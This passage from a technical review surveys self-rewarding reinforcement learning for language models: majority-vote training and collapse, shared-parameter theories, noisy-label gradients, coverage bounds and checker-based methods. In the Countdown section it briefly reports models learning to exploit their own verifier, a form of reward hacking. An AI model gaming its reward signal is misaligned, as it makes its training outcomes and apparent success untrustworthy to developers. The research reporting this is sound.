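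A fall below 1% across a whole training set means nearly every response is wrong and still earns a reward. Sharpening each question separately would not normally produce this. If a model's most common answer is initially right on a tenth of the questions, sharpening would make it certain of those correct answers, and reward accuracy would level off near 10%. To fall below 1%, the model must stop giving correct answers that had been winning the vote, which suggests that training on some questions changes the answers to others.

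### Improving the model before the loop starts

Rahman and colleagues tested whether preparation could rescue a poor starting model. They fine-tuned the base version of Llama-3.2-3B on 43,500 mathematics problems, using either full written reasoning or only the final solutions. They also made versions that were first trained on 52 billion tokens of mathematical text. They then applied majority-vote training to all versions.

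Only the versions fine-tuned on full reasoning improved substantially, and the extra reading increased their gains. The extra reading was not enough by itself, since the version then trained only on final solutions failed. Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, which Meta had already tuned extensively to follow instructions, stayed flat or got worse.

This suggests that a poor start need not be permanent, but the improvement came from outside the loop. Rahman and colleagues had kept only reasoning that ended in a correct answer. The full-reasoning set also had about 1 billion tokens, compared with 0.27 billion in the set of final solutions, so the amount of text may have contributed as well as its content.

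The researchers think the reasoning helps because it makes the model more faithful, meaning that its written steps support its final answer. In earlier runs with true labels on mathematics, Llama often reached correct answers through steps that did not justify them, and did so more often than Qwen. Llama's responses were also more varied, yet it improved less on new problems, so variety alone was a poor guide to how well a model would learn. Faithfulness could become a useful measure of a starting model, but the estimates so far come from another language model's judgements of 16 responses to each of eight problems.

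### Capable models trained on their own text

Researchers disagree about how much the starting model matters in generational model collapse too. Nakamura, Kiyomaru and colleagues (2026) noticed in *Demystifying Mixed Outcomes of Self-Training* that studies reporting improvement tend to use capable models, carefully designed data generation and tests of practical skills, while those reporting collapse tend to use tiny models, text generated with little guidance, and perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts real text. Any of these differences could explain the conflicting results.

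To separate them, Nakamura and colleagues combined capable models (OLMo-2 with 7 and 13 billion parameters) with a simple way of producing data, and measured both skills and perplexity. In each of three rounds, a model wrote a billion tokens and then trained on them. It started each text either with no prompt or from a short piece of real text.

After three rounds, the smaller model's average score on six benchmarks fell from 59.9 to between 58.4 and 59.0, depending on how the texts began. The larger model's fell from 65.3 to between 63.1 and 63.6. Perplexity also worsened in every case. These losses are modest, but they show that collapse is not limited to tiny models or to one measure.

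In a test similar to using a confidence reward, the smaller model generated three times as much text as it needed and kept the third that was most predictable under its own probabilities. After one round, its average score was 59.8, compared with 59.5 without selection and 59.9 before training. Selecting by confidence may have limited the decline, but it did not improve the model.

The researchers also continued training on real text, to check that their training settings were not to blame. This raised the smaller model's average to 60.6. The larger model's score stayed at 65.3 with real text but fell to 64.5 with an equal amount of its own text.

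Nakamura and colleagues conclude that successful self-improvement probably depends on carefully designed methods that bring in outside knowledge. Their experiments are consistent with this but do not test it directly, because they never ran such a method. The AIME result with majority voting is a partial counterexample, since Qwen2.5-Math-7B improved well beyond its original majority-vote accuracy without training on ground-truth answers.

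## Why questions trained together can fail together or correct each other

He et al. found that whether a model collapses depends on how many questions it trains on together, which would not happen if voting only sharpened the answers to each question separately. They trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base by majority vote on random subsets of DAPO-17k with 32, 128, 512, 2,048, 8,192 or 16,384 questions. Each run lasted 600 steps, with 32 questions per step. The model remained stable with 32 and 128 questions and collapsed with 512 or more. In repeats with three random seeds, it never collapsed with 32 questions and always did with 512.

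Every run had the same number of steps, so the model trained on each question 600 times in the smallest set, about 38 times in the set of 512, and barely more than once in the largest. Too much repetition therefore cannot explain the collapse. In the smallest run, the votes quickly became nearly unanimous and then provided little training signal, which may partly explain why that run was stable.

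He and colleagues suggest that training on a small set of questions makes the model memorise isolated facts without changing its general behaviour. As evidence, they report that after 600 steps, the model's KL divergence from the original was only 0.057 with 32 questions and about twice that with 512. They define this divergence over whole responses, but the figure is too small for that. Raising the probability of a single answer from 50% to near certainty requires a divergence of at least about ln 2, or 0.69, so the reported figure is probably an average per token. They also measured it on the training questions, so it does not directly show how much the model changed elsewhere.

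A similar run on the 40 questions of AMC 2023, another school competition, also stayed stable and raised accuracy on AIME 2024. But models can still collapse when trained on small sets. *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* reports majority-vote training of five instruction-tuned models on the 30 questions of AIME 2025. Qwen2.5-1.5B and Llama-3.2-3B, which started at 0.8% and 0.3% accuracy, collapsed. The other three, which started between 2.4% and 8.0%, did not.

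### Improving on other questions by training on wrong votes

He et al. also trained a model on 32 questions for which its most common answer was nearly always wrong. To select them, they drew 64 responses to each DAPO question and kept questions whose most common answer was wrong and made up more than 40% of the responses. Training used only eight responses per question, so the most common answer was right for one or two questions in a few early steps. After 100 steps, it was wrong for all 32. The model grew more certain of its wrong answers, yet its accuracy on AIME 2024 and AMC 2023 rose.

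Some of that gain may come from formatting, since the run had no comparison with random rewards.

A smaller experiment by He et al. suggests what else may be happening. They trained the model on six questions, one at a time, using its own log-probability as the reward. On each question, the highest-reward response was mostly wrong. During this training, the model's greedy answers to two other questions changed from wrong to right. The same two answers had become right when the model trained on those questions directly, so it already tended to rank a correct response first, and a general increase in confidence would have been enough to make that response its greedy answer. The sharpening caused by wrong votes carried over to questions where the model's preferences were better.

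### A parameter that all questions share

Peize Ding's *Collective Dynamics of Self-Reinforcement* (October 2026) proposes an explanation for the effect of set size. Questions share the network's parameters, and some changes to those parameters move all the answers in the same direction, such as towards short answers or towards one number, such as 0. The answer 0 also appears in *Co-rewarding* (2025) after majority-vote training.

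Ding reduces the situation to N questions with two possible answers each, A and B. The log-odds of answer A on question i are

z_i = u_i + λv

where u_i belongs to that question alone, all questions share v, and λ sets how strongly v affects each of them. With a step size of η, one training step changes the log-odds on average by

(η/N) × F(z_i) + ηλ² × (the average of F over all questions)

F is the average push that voting gives to the log-odds of a single question. The first term is the question's own sharpening, which shrinks as N grows because the model trains on that question less often. The second term is the shared push, which does not shrink because every question contributes to it.

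If half the questions lean towards A and half towards B, all equally strongly, their pushes on v cancel. If chance then moves all the questions slightly towards A, the model becomes more confident on those that leaned towards A and less confident on the others. With three votes per question, F increases with confidence until the leading answer has a probability of about 79%. Below that level, the A questions therefore push v harder than the B questions push it back, and the shift grows. Above it, F decreases with confidence, so the B questions push harder and the shift shrinks.

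For example, if the leading answers have a probability of 62% (a log-odds of 0.5), a common shift of 0.1 towards A creates an average push of about 0.010 in the same direction. If their probability is 88%, the same shift creates a push of 0.004 back towards B.

### The critical number of questions

A common shift can grow only until the questions' own sharpening takes them past 79%. With more questions, that takes longer, so the shift has more time to grow. By the time the questions reach 79%, it has grown by a factor of

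(F*/F(a))^(λ²N)

Here a is the initial confidence, measured as the log-odds of each question's leading answer, and F(a) is the push at that confidence. F* is the peak value of F, about 0.096. If random sampling gives the shift an initial size of δ, it reaches a size of about 1 and starts to overturn answers when the number of questions is roughly

N_c = ln(1/δ) / (λ² ln[F*/F(a)])

With λ = 0.1, δ = 0.01 and a = 0.5, N_c is about 900. At N = 900, the ratio F*/F(a) is 1.67 and the exponent λ²N is 9, which multiplies the initial shift by about 100. Raising a to 1, which gives each leading answer a probability of 73%, increases N_c to about 8,000. If every leading answer starts with a probability above 79%, a small shift dies away however many questions there are.

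The formula also fits the largest set in the size experiment. That set collapsed even though the model trained on most of its questions only once, because the shared push does not depend on repeating a question.

### What the simulations found

Ding simulated the two-answer model with random votes and small batches, starting with 80% of the leading answers correct. With λ = 0.1 and a = 0.5, the threshold was about 536 questions. Above it, the voting reward rose to 0.999 while accuracy fell to 50%, because every question ended with the same answer. Below it, accuracy stayed near 80%. Near the threshold, the same settings could lead to either outcome, depending on the random samples.

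The simulated threshold is lower than 900 partly because the noise was greater than δ = 0.01 implies, and partly because a shift smaller than 1 can overturn weakly held answers. In most simulations, collapse began when λ²N ln[F*/F(a)] reached about 2.6, rather than 4.6, the value for δ = 0.01.

The strength of the shared parameter, λ, mattered most. Raising it from 0.035 to 0.28 cut the threshold from 5,750 questions to 60. Batch size had a much weaker effect. Increasing it from 8 to 128 questions raised the threshold from 355 to 765. Switching to Adam, a common optimiser for training language models, made the threshold about nine times higher at the same λ.

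Larger voting groups also raised the threshold, from 548 questions with three responses each to 1,557 with 16. Yet the runs on all of DAPO-17k collapsed sooner with more responses per question. These results can both be true if 17,000 questions exceed the threshold for all these group sizes, because larger groups also strengthen the push and so speed up the collapse.

Nobody has measured λ in a pretrained language model. With a suitable value of λ, the formula can reproduce a threshold between 128 and 512 questions, but it did not predict that threshold in advance. Ding acknowledges this and calls measuring λ the most important next step.

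### A test on a small Transformer

The six-question experiment suggested that sharpening one answer can also sharpen the model's preferred answers to other questions. The two-answer model leaves out this helpful effect. When Ding added it to the simulations, the threshold rose, and when the effect was strong enough, no run collapsed even with 32,768 questions.

Real networks have both kinds of connection between questions, so Ding trained a small Transformer, the type of network behind most language models, to decide whether the first three of six digits had a larger sum than the last three. It trained briefly on true labels, then on majority votes alone. One version was 82% accurate when the voting began. None of its six runs collapsed with 16 questions, and all six collapsed with 512 or more.

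Ding built another version in which swapping the two halves of the input always reversed the answer. This removes the shared direction, and none of its 168 runs collapsed. The design partly guarantees that result, because such a network must give each answer to half of all possible inputs and so cannot answer A to everything. The more informative result is that collapse returned when Ding added an adjustable bias that moved all the answers together. With a strong bias, 335 of 336 runs collapsed.

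Ding also measured the connections between questions before the voting began and used them to predict which runs would collapse. The predictions matched the usual outcome for 71% of the combinations of network and set size, slightly below the 73% that always predicting collapse would have matched. They were better at ranking the runs by risk. The clearest failure was a network that started so confident that the theory predicted almost no growth in a common shift, yet it collapsed in 17 of 42 runs. Initial confidence fully protects the simplified model, but a real network can still collapse.

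### Rewarding a balanced mix of answers

If collapse means giving every question the same answer, one remedy is to reward variety across questions. Ding adds a marginal-entropy bonus, which is largest when the answers in a batch divide evenly between A and B. The model can still become certain about each question, but the bonus counteracts any shift of all the answers toward the same one. The theory predicts that a bonus weight above 0.5 always stops this shift. In simulations with up to 8,192 questions, no run with a weight of at least 0.5 collapsed, and accuracy stayed close to its original level.

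In the Transformer, none of the 24 runs with a bonus weight of 0.5 or more gave nearly every question the same answer, compared with seven of eight runs without the bonus. Accuracy still fell to about chance. The networks became confident and gave a balanced mix of answers, but they followed an arbitrary rule unrelated to the sums.

Ding traces this failure to other shared directions. A change that pushes half the questions towards A and the other half towards B keeps the totals balanced, and voting can amplify it in the same way. A developer who watched only the variety of answers would have missed this failure. The bonus also pushes the model away from the truth when the true answers are not fairly evenly divided.

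### Wrong votes that cancel out

The same sharing of parameters can also make wrong votes less harmful. Wilson, Huang and Huang (2026), in *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients*, compare the update that a batch of majority votes produces with the update that true labels would produce on the same responses. They split the voted update into two parts:

voted update = (1 − s) × true-label update + E

The shrinkage s is the fraction of the true-label update that is missing from the voting update. It shortens the step without changing its direction. E is perpendicular to the true-label update, and the misdirection is the length of E divided by the length of that update.

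Each question contributes a list of changes to the parameters, which we can picture as an arrow, and the update is the sum of these arrows. Arrows with no common direction partly cancel, so the length of their sum grows with the square root of their number. If they have even a slight common direction, the length eventually grows in proportion to their number. Once batches are large, quadrupling the batch size therefore doubles the unrelated errors but roughly quadruples the contributions' shared component. Wrong votes would then do little harm to the direction of training, provided their errors are unrelated.

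Wilson and colleagues found that the errors from wrong votes on different questions were nearly unrelated. In Qwen3-4B-Base, their average cosine was at most 0.0004, about the same as for random rewards. (A cosine of 1 means the same direction, and 0 means right angles.) The true-label contributions of different questions were more similar, with an average cosine of 0.022 on questions with a correct majority and 0.007 on the others. Wilson and colleagues estimate that, for this model, the common part of the true-label updates outweighs the rest of those updates in batches of more than about 40 questions.

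They then compared whole updates for five Qwen and Llama models with 1.7 to 8 billion parameters. True-label updates from different questions had cosines with each other between 0.37 and 0.84, depending on the model. Cosines between voted and true-label updates were almost as high, at 0.36 to 0.83. After correcting for the noise from sampling questions, they estimated that the cosines between voted and true-label updates were all within about 0.01 of 1. The estimates are less certain for the two Llama models, where an angle of about 20 degrees is still possible.

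In batches of 64 or more questions, a question's own contribution accounted for less than 1% of the change in the model's output on that question. This helps to explain how training can correct the model on a question even when the majority vote for that question is wrong. One batch contained 76 questions with a wrong majority, and the update based on majority votes still made correct responses more likely on 82% of them.

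Wilson and colleagues excluded questions from their main measurements if none of the 16 responses was correct, because true labels provide nothing to learn from in those cases. A vote can still reward a wrong answer to such a question. When the researchers included every question in a batch from Qwen3-4B-Base, the corrected cosine remained close to 1, but misdirection rose from 0.43 to 0.75. A poor starting model has the least chance of recovering on the excluded questions, which also add a good deal of error to each finite batch.

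### Flipping labels at random and by a rule

To separate the effect of the number of errors from the effect of what they have in common, Wilson and colleagues corrupted true labels on responses from Qwen3-1.7B-Base in two ways. One method flipped labels at random. The other flipped the labels of the longest correct responses and the shortest incorrect ones, which favoured short responses on every question. The table shows the corrected cosine between each method's update and the true-label update.

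| Approximate share of labels flipped | Flipped at random | Flipped according to length |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.00 | 0.77 |
| 20% | 1.01 | 0.29 |
| 30% | 1.04 | −0.13 |

Values slightly above 1 are estimation error. If each label flips with probability q, the expected update is (1 − 2q) times the original. When q is 30%, the update keeps its direction but is only 40% as long. If the flips instead follow a common rule, the same number of errors turns the update away from the direction the true labels would give.

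Some self-rewards have this kind of common bias. Self-certainty, adjusted for response length, had a corrected cosine of 0.97 for Qwen3-1.7B-Base but only 0.79 and 0.76 for the two Llama models. Majority voting differs from true labels only on questions where the vote is wrong, so it has fewer chances to favour the same kind of response across questions.

### Why true labels still end ahead

Training produced different models even though the directions at each step were nearly identical. Wilson and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B-Base once with votes and once with true labels, using the same 256 questions per step in the same order. After 20 steps, the accuracy of a single response on MATH-500 had risen by 24 percentage points with votes and 26 with true labels. But the accuracy of a 64-response vote rose from 74.7% to only 77.2% with votes, compared with 84.5% with true labels. Training on votes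 mostly brought single responses closer to the model's original vote, while training on true labels also improved the vote.

Training on majority votes did correct some answers to questions outside the training set. The original model's majority answer was wrong on 66 hard questions, and after 20 steps of training the majority answer was correct on 13 of them (about 20%). Resampling from the unchanged model would have changed about 7%. The majority answer went from correct to wrong on 3 of the 68 questions where it was originally correct.

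Wilson and colleagues do not fully explain the remaining gap. Doubling the batch to 512 questions did not close it, so noise within each batch is probably not the main cause. Errors might instead add up from one step to the next. Across nine checkpoints, the errors at different steps had an average cosine similarity of 0.03, compared with 0.40 for true-label updates and 0.001 for random rewards. Their sum grew slightly faster than the sum of unrelated errors would. The effect is small over this short period and may not account for the whole gap.

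The update also depended on which version of the model produced the labels. At step 20, labels from the original model produced only 63% of the true-label update, compared with 98% for votes from the current model, though both were right about equally often. Keeping the original model's labels may therefore slow learning at each step, even though it made training more stable in the runs by Shafayat and colleagues.

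### An experiment that could decide

Both theories attribute the danger to what errors on different questions have in common, and they may describe different stages of the same process. The common shift in Ding's equations starts no larger than sampling noise, so the first errors would look unrelated even in a run that later collapses. Wilson and colleagues measured gradients until step 20 and did not analyse the sharp rise in entropy after step 15 in the model trained on votes.

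Shafayat and colleagues tracked their model until it collapsed and found that its divergence from the original model jumped when accuracy began to fall. The self-reward rose suddenly at about the same time. This pattern is consistent with a shift that grows exponentially, but divergence measures only distance, so it does not show whether the errors had come to share a direction.

The theories lead to different advice about data. Wilson and colleagues recommend fresh and varied questions, because errors could build up on questions the model sees repeatedly. Their runs covered less than a quarter of the available questions, so they did not test repetition. Ding's equations imply that a large set of undecided questions is the greater danger. The size experiment supports Ding on this point, since the model was stable after 600 passes through 32 questions but collapsed after about one pass through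 16,384.

However, that experiment used batches of only 32 questions. For the same model, Wilson and colleagues estimate that the part of the true-label updates that questions share outweighs the rest only in batches of more than 43. Wrong votes may therefore have cancelled poorly. But the same applies to the small sets, so batch size alone does not explain why only the larger sets collapsed.

Repeating the size experiment with batches of 32 and 256 would help settle the question, especially if researchers tracked how closely the errors aligned until the model collapsed. If cancellation within batches protects the model, larger batches should delay or prevent collapse. If Ding is right, batch size should move the threshold only modestly, and the errors should begin to align well before accuracy falls.

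### Confidence protects wrong answers too

Ding suggests starting with questions on which the model is already confident, but has not tested this. The closest evidence comes from Shafayat and colleagues, whose model kept improving on the easiest third of DAPO, even when they selected that third by vote share alone. That third has about 5,800 questions, far more than the 512 that led to collapse in the size experiment, so confidence probably helped. However, the two studies used different models and settings.

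The confidence that protects a model from drifting towards a common wrong answer also preserves the mistakes it starts with. In Ding's simulations of confident models, the leading answer did not change on any question, even with ten times the usual training. Accuracy stayed at 80% because the models kept their wrong leading answers on the other 20% of questions. The protection begins when every leading answer has a probability of 79%, which corresponds to a final-answer κ of about 1.27. An undecided model can drift towards a common wrong answer, but training on other questions can also correct its mistakes.

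*On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* notes that a developer without outside supervision generally cannot tell whether a decisive majority answer is correct.

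## Escaping with outside information, and how many attempts it takes

With an outside check, such as running a program or verifying a proof, the starting model only has to produce a correct answer occasionally, even if a wrong answer is more likely, because the checker can identify the correct one and training can reward it. Escape therefore depends on p, the total probability of correct responses, and on how many responses the developer can draw.

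### The number of attempts

Since n independent attempts all miss with probability (1 − p)ⁿ, the number of attempts needed to bring the failure chance down to δ is

n = ln(1/δ) / (−ln(1 − p)) ≈ ln(1/δ) / p

The approximation works because −ln(1 − p) is close to p when p is small. For a 95% chance of success, ln(1/0.05) is about 3, which gives the earlier figure of about 300 attempts at p = 0.01. Raising the chance to 99.9% takes only about 690 attempts. Rarer answers take many more, because the number of attempts grows in proportion to 1/p. At p = 0.0001, a 95% chance takes about 30,000 attempts.

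Voting doesn't use these rare successes. If 1% of the model's responses to 17 × 24 end in 408 and 5% in 398, 300 responses contain about three correct ones. A checker accepts those three, while a vote almost always picks 398.

Once training can reward the correct answer, repeated rounds help. The exact update from the voting theory still applies, but it now multiplies the odds of the correct answer by e^(1/β) in each round, whether or not it is the most common answer. With β = 1, a probability of 0.01 rises to 0.03, 0.07, 0.17, 0.36 and 0.60 over five rounds. The attempts needed for a 95% chance of a correct response fall from 299 to 111, 42, 17, 7 and 4. The first round still needs 299 attempts, but each round reduces the number needed in the next, which is the kind of recovery that Fu and colleagues could not establish for self-rewards.

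### Averages over many questions

Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training*, measure a starting model by its response coverage, the average over prompts of 1/p, where p is the probability the model gives to the correct responses. This is the condition number κ with the correct responses in place of the mode, so a model that is nearly certain of wrong answers scores very badly even though its κ is nearly perfect. If one draws N responses per prompt and keeps the one with the highest true reward, the average chance of failure is at most the response coverage divided by N.

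Like κ, the average can be inflated by a small share of very hard questions. If p is 0.5 on 99% of questions and one in a million on the rest, response coverage is about 10,000, and the bound guarantees a 1% failure rate only after a million attempts per question. But ten attempts per question are enough to bring the failure rate down to about 1.1%.

Chen, Huang and colleagues (2025) introduce a more informative measure, the coverage profile, in *The Coverage Principle*. When each question has one correct response, the coverage profile is the share of questions on which the model gives that response a probability of 1/N or less. In the example, it is 1% for N = 100. They prove that the failure rate of picking the best of N attempts matches this share, up to constant factors.

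They also trained models on a graph-reasoning task and found that coverage could get worse even as the models kept getting closer to the distribution of their training data. For large N, the coverage profile predicted pass@N better than that distance did, so a model that predicts text better is not always the better starting point.

### Why true rewards do not make coverage free

A cleverer search might do better than drawing responses at random and hoping for a success. In *Is a Good Foundation Necessary for Efficient Reinforcement Learning?*, Foster, Mhammedi and Rohatgi (2025) work out how much better, counting the responses drawn from the model separately from the calls to the reward. They study linear softmax models with d features. Their coverage coefficient, C, is the largest factor by which the ideal trained model raises the probability of any response.

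The lower bound comes from a single prompt with one hidden good response. The learner may sample from any model in the class, but only a model that points almost exactly towards the hidden response produces it often. Searching for such a model takes a number of samples exponential in β²d. The alternative is to draw responses from the starting model until the good one appears, which takes about C samples. Unless the learner asks for rewards on at least an eighth of all possible responses, it needs at least the smaller of these two numbers of samples.

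A strong penalty limits the number of attempts needed, but only by limiting how likely training can make a correct response. With rewards between 0 and 1 and β = 0.1, the ideal penalised model can raise a response's probability by a factor of at most e¹⁰, or about 22,000. A correct response that starts at one in a billion would reach only about one in 45,000 after perfect training.

Calls to the reward are easier to reduce. Foster and colleagues propose SpannerSampling, an algorithm that draws many pairs of responses but requests rewards only for pairs that differ in a way earlier queries have not covered. Because rewards in this setting depend linearly on d features, the number of calls grows with d and not with C. This helps when each check needs an expert or a long proof search, although the model must still generate enough responses to make up for poor coverage. They also prove that no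 algorithm in this setting can both keep reward calls low and run in polynomial time if it explores only with ordinary trained models from the class. SpannerSampling avoids this limit by filtering extra samples each time it produces a response.

When the rewards have no known pattern, the learner also needs many checks. *Taming Imperfect Process Verifiers* (2025) considers a starting model that produces random strings of bits and a reward for those in a hidden set. In its setting, a learner that makes at most C/40 checks has at most a one-in-four chance, averaged over the possible hidden sets, of finding any string in the set.

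### When the cost is exponential in length

Poor coverage hurts most on long solutions. If a problem takes 20 steps and the model gets each one right half the time, the whole solution is right about once in a million attempts, and a 95% chance of at least one correct solution takes about three million. If a checker could approve each step as the model writes it, the model would repeat only the failed steps and need about 40 step attempts on average.

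Mousavi-Hosseini and Erdogdu (2026), in *Post-Training with Policy Gradients*, prove results of this form for a linear model that writes N tokens, choosing each from k possibilities, where every prompt has exactly one correct response. When the reward comes only at the end of the response, the number of reward calls needed depends on the prompts the starting model is least likely to answer correctly. For an error rate of 5%, for example, it grows with 1/p, where p is the starting model's probability of answering correctly near the fifth percentile of prompts, ranked from lowest probability to highest. If the model does no better than random guessing on those prompts, the number can reach kᴺ, which is exponential in the response length.

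Long answers therefore do not always take exponentially many attempts. Far fewer are enough if the starting model gives the correct response a probability that shrinks only polynomially with length. The exponential bound also assumes a single acceptable response, whereas a real mathematics problem usually has many valid derivations. But where the bound applies, Mousavi-Hosseini and Erdogdu show that better pretraining methods do not remove it. In their worst case, a model with too few labelled examples is no better than guessing on the hard questions, and one with enough already reaches the target error without reinforcement learning.

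Qwen3-8B showed a similar pattern on MATH-500. The post-trained model answered correctly more often than its base model up to a certain level of difficulty, beyond which both failed completely.

Step-by-step rewards reduce the worst-case number of calls from about kᴺ to about N × k, ignoring the terms for the target error and the margin. With ten possible tokens and 20 positions, that is 200 calls instead of 10²⁰. The starting model then needs only a reasonable chance of producing the next correct token after a correct beginning. In a small simulation, questions that started with almost no chance of success improved only when rewards were given step by step, and stayed near zero under final rewards. Foster and colleagues also replace coverage of whole responses with coverage of single tokens, under an extra assumption about which models can represent the ideal solution.

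These savings rely on a step checker that never makes mistakes. Real checkers usually estimate how promising a partial solution is. *On the Power of (Approximate) Reward Models for Inference-Time Scaling* (2026) proves that with such estimates, the computation needed can still grow exponentially with response length. Only a small Bellman error avoids this, meaning that the score of a partial response nearly matches its expected score after the next token.

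### How training can lose a good start

A model can lose good initial coverage even when the rewards are true. Huang, Jiang and colleagues construct a case in which the best response starts with a probability of at least one in six. They train with REINFORCE, using exact gradients, which remove sampling noise. The average reward rises at every step, but the probability of the best response falls to an exponentially small value before it recovers. For a target error of ε, that value is roughly exp(−c/√ε), where c is a constant, and the number of training steps grows accordingly.

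A smaller example shows how the loss begins. Suppose the best response has a reward of 1 and a probability of 0.17, a decent one has a reward of 0.9 and a probability of 0.60, and the remaining probability is spread over many worthless responses. The average reward is 0.71. REINFORCE changes each response's log-weight in proportion to its probability times the difference between its reward and the average. This product is 0.05 for the best response and 0.11 for the decent one. The decent response's log-weight therefore grows faster, and its probability rises while the probability of every other response falls, including the best one.

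On a single question with right-or-wrong rewards, the average reward is the probability of a correct response, so one can't rise while the other falls. The average reward can rise while that probability falls if rewards are graded, as with partial credit, or if several questions share parameters.

A penalty tied to the original model does not prevent the loss, because a penalty weak enough to let the model get close to the best reward also lets the best response lose probability first. Huang, Jiang and colleagues instead measure the penalty from the most recent model and reset that reference regularly, which allows a strong penalty and small, safe improvements. In their simulation, which reset the reference every 100 steps, coverage kept improving and training converged sooner. With true rewards, this resetting lets the best response's advantage compound, whereas under majority voting it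 lets a narrow lead for 398 compound.

### Self-verification on an arithmetic puzzle

For some tasks, a model may be able to check its own answers because checking is so much easier than solving. He and colleagues tested this on Countdown, a puzzle where the player combines given numbers to reach a target. Finding a way to make 46 from 3, 7 and 25 takes much longer than confirming that 3 × 7 + 25 = 46.

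Qwen3-1.7B-Base and Qwen3-4B-Base were trained on 4,000 puzzles and tested on another 1,000. Each model wrote a solution and was then prompted to judge whether it was correct. That judgment was used as the reward. Both models reached higher accuracy with this reward than with one based on their own log-probabilities.

Around step 200, the verdicts became less accurate as the model started to exploit its own checker. Accuracy then recovered, and the share of correct rewards settled above one half. This is weak evidence of good judgement, because once most solutions were correct, a judge that approved everything would also be right more than half the time. The true success rate rose throughout, which is better evidence.

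The method depended on how well the model followed instructions. Qwen3-1.7B, which had already been trained to follow them, improved from just over 60% to more than 80% and worked with both verification prompts that He and colleagues tried, while the base model worked with only one.

He and colleagues class this as an external reward, but the verdicts still come from the model being trained. This makes the reward closer to the written verdicts of earlier self-rewarding loops, applied to a task that the model judges much better than it solves. A short program could check Countdown answers perfectly, so the experiment matters mainly as a test for tasks where no such program exists but checking is still easy.

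### Votes that need a proof

JURY-RL uses a checker outside the model. Chen, Fu and colleagues draw eight responses to each mathematics problem and take the most common answer. An automated system then translates the problem into Lean and tries to prove that the answer is right. If the proof succeeds, the responses with that answer get a reward of 1. Checking only one answer per problem reduces the amount of checking, but a correct answer is never checked if it isn't the most common one.

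When no proof appears, a fallback rule called ResZero redistributes the rewards. It ranks the minority answers by their support among the other minority responses and slightly penalises the majority answer. Suppose five responses to 17 × 24 end in 398, two in 408 and one in 418, and the proof for 398 fails. After GRPO's normalization, the advantage is about +1.2 for each 408 response, −2.3 for the 418 response and −0.03 for each 398 response. The rule therefore barely lowers the probability of 398. It mainly moves probability from 418 to 408, which could later win the vote and be checked itself.

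The rule behaves differently if all the dissenters agree with one another. With six responses for one answer and two for another, the ranking among dissenters cancels out and normalization magnifies the small penalty. The dissenters then have an advantage of +1.73 and the majority −0.58, whereas majority voting would reverse both signs. This helps if the majority is wrong, but it favours a wrong answer if the majority is right and the prover failed to find the proof.

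Chen, Fu and colleagues trained three models on 7,500 problems. The table gives average scores on nine benchmarks of mathematics, code, instruction following and general knowledge.

| Model | Before training | Majority voting | Proofs, with no reward if the proof fails | JURY-RL | True labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B-Base | 24.0 | 32.6 | 33.5 | 35.4 | 35.6 |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 28.0 | 30.9 | 30.6 | 31.9 | 31.5 |
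| Qwen2.5-7B | 29.5 | 41.4 | 43.2 | 43.9 | 43.9 |

JURY-RL performs about as well as training on true labels and beats majority voting by one to three points. Another comparison in the paper makes it hard to know how much of that lead is luck. In one variant, the majority answer gets the reward whether or not the proof succeeds. As described, this is plain majority voting, yet the variant scored 28.3, 30.6 and 34.2 on the three models, up to seven points below the runs labelled majority voting.

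Chen, Fu and colleagues read this as evidence that rewarding an unverified majority speeds up collapse. But the two methods use the same rule, so one should not collapse faster than the other. Either the implementations differed in some undescribed way, or two runs of the same method can differ by more than JURY-RL's lead. Repeated runs with different random seeds would show which explanation is right.

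### Two models that label for each other

Co-RL has no checker at all. Each model instead learns from the majority vote of a different model, which may not share its mistakes. Yang, Bian and colleagues (2026), in *Co-RL*, analyse the simplest case, with two models, A and B, and one question that has a correct answer and a single wrong one. If the models answer correctly with probabilities p_A and p_B, then on average

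dp_A/dt = q(p_A) × [2V(p_B) − 1]

dp_B/dt = q(p_B) × [2V(p_A) − 1]

Here V(p) is the chance that a majority vote is right when each response is right with probability p. The factor q is always positive, so it affects the speed of the change but not its direction. Model A improves whenever B's vote is more often right than wrong, regardless of which answer A itself is more likely to give.

Suppose A starts at 0.9 and B at 0.2. A's votes raise B and B's votes lower A, but with three votes each, B rises almost four times as fast as A falls, and both end up correct. A falls more slowly because it is already so consistent that it has few dissenting responses to reinforce.

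The outcome depends on whether the two starting probabilities add up to more than 1. If they do, both models converge to the correct answer, and if they add up to less than 1, both converge to the wrong one. A sum of exactly 1 stays at 1, because A's votes are right as often as B's are wrong and the two changes cancel. A sum that starts above or below 1 therefore can't cross to the other side.

Two models that both start below one half therefore always end wrong. Co-RL can also make a model end wrong when it would have ended right on its own. If A starts at 0.6 and B at 0.3, training each on its own votes would leave A right and B wrong, but training them on each other's votes makes both wrong. Yang and colleagues stress that Co-RL enlarges the region in which both models end up right, but by symmetry it equally enlarges the region in which both end up wrong. The method helps only if, when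 the models disagree, the correct one tends to be more confident.

The benchmark results suggest that this condition often holds for mathematics. The models trained in pairs, one Qwen and one Llama, on problems from MATH. One model in each pair saw the questions as reworded by DeepSeek-R1. The averages cover seven tests of mathematics, code and science.

| Model | Before training | Own majority votes | Partner's votes | True labels |
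|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 42.1 | 47.3 | 49.3 | 47.4 |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 38.7 | 43.1 | 43.9 | 43.0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 50.4 | 54.9 | 58.3 | 57.9 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 44.7 | 46.1 | 47.7 | 47.1 |

Pairs seem to gain more when the partners differ. Before training, exactly one model of a mixed pair was right on 29% to 31% of problems, compared with 19% to 25% for two copies from the same family. Across 12 runs, the pairs that disagreed more at the end had gained more over ordinary majority voting. Late in training, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct each scored about 22 percentage points higher on MATH-500 than when they trained on their own votes, largely because those solo runs had collapsed by then.

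A weaker partner can still be useful. Qwen2.5-7B reached 57.4% when it trained together with the 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5, compared with 55.8% when the smaller model only supplied the rewards. A partner that learns during training can provide better labels later.

The votes can still be wrong. Models trained on similar text may share a misconception, and under the equations both models then converge to it.

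### Checkers that make mistakes

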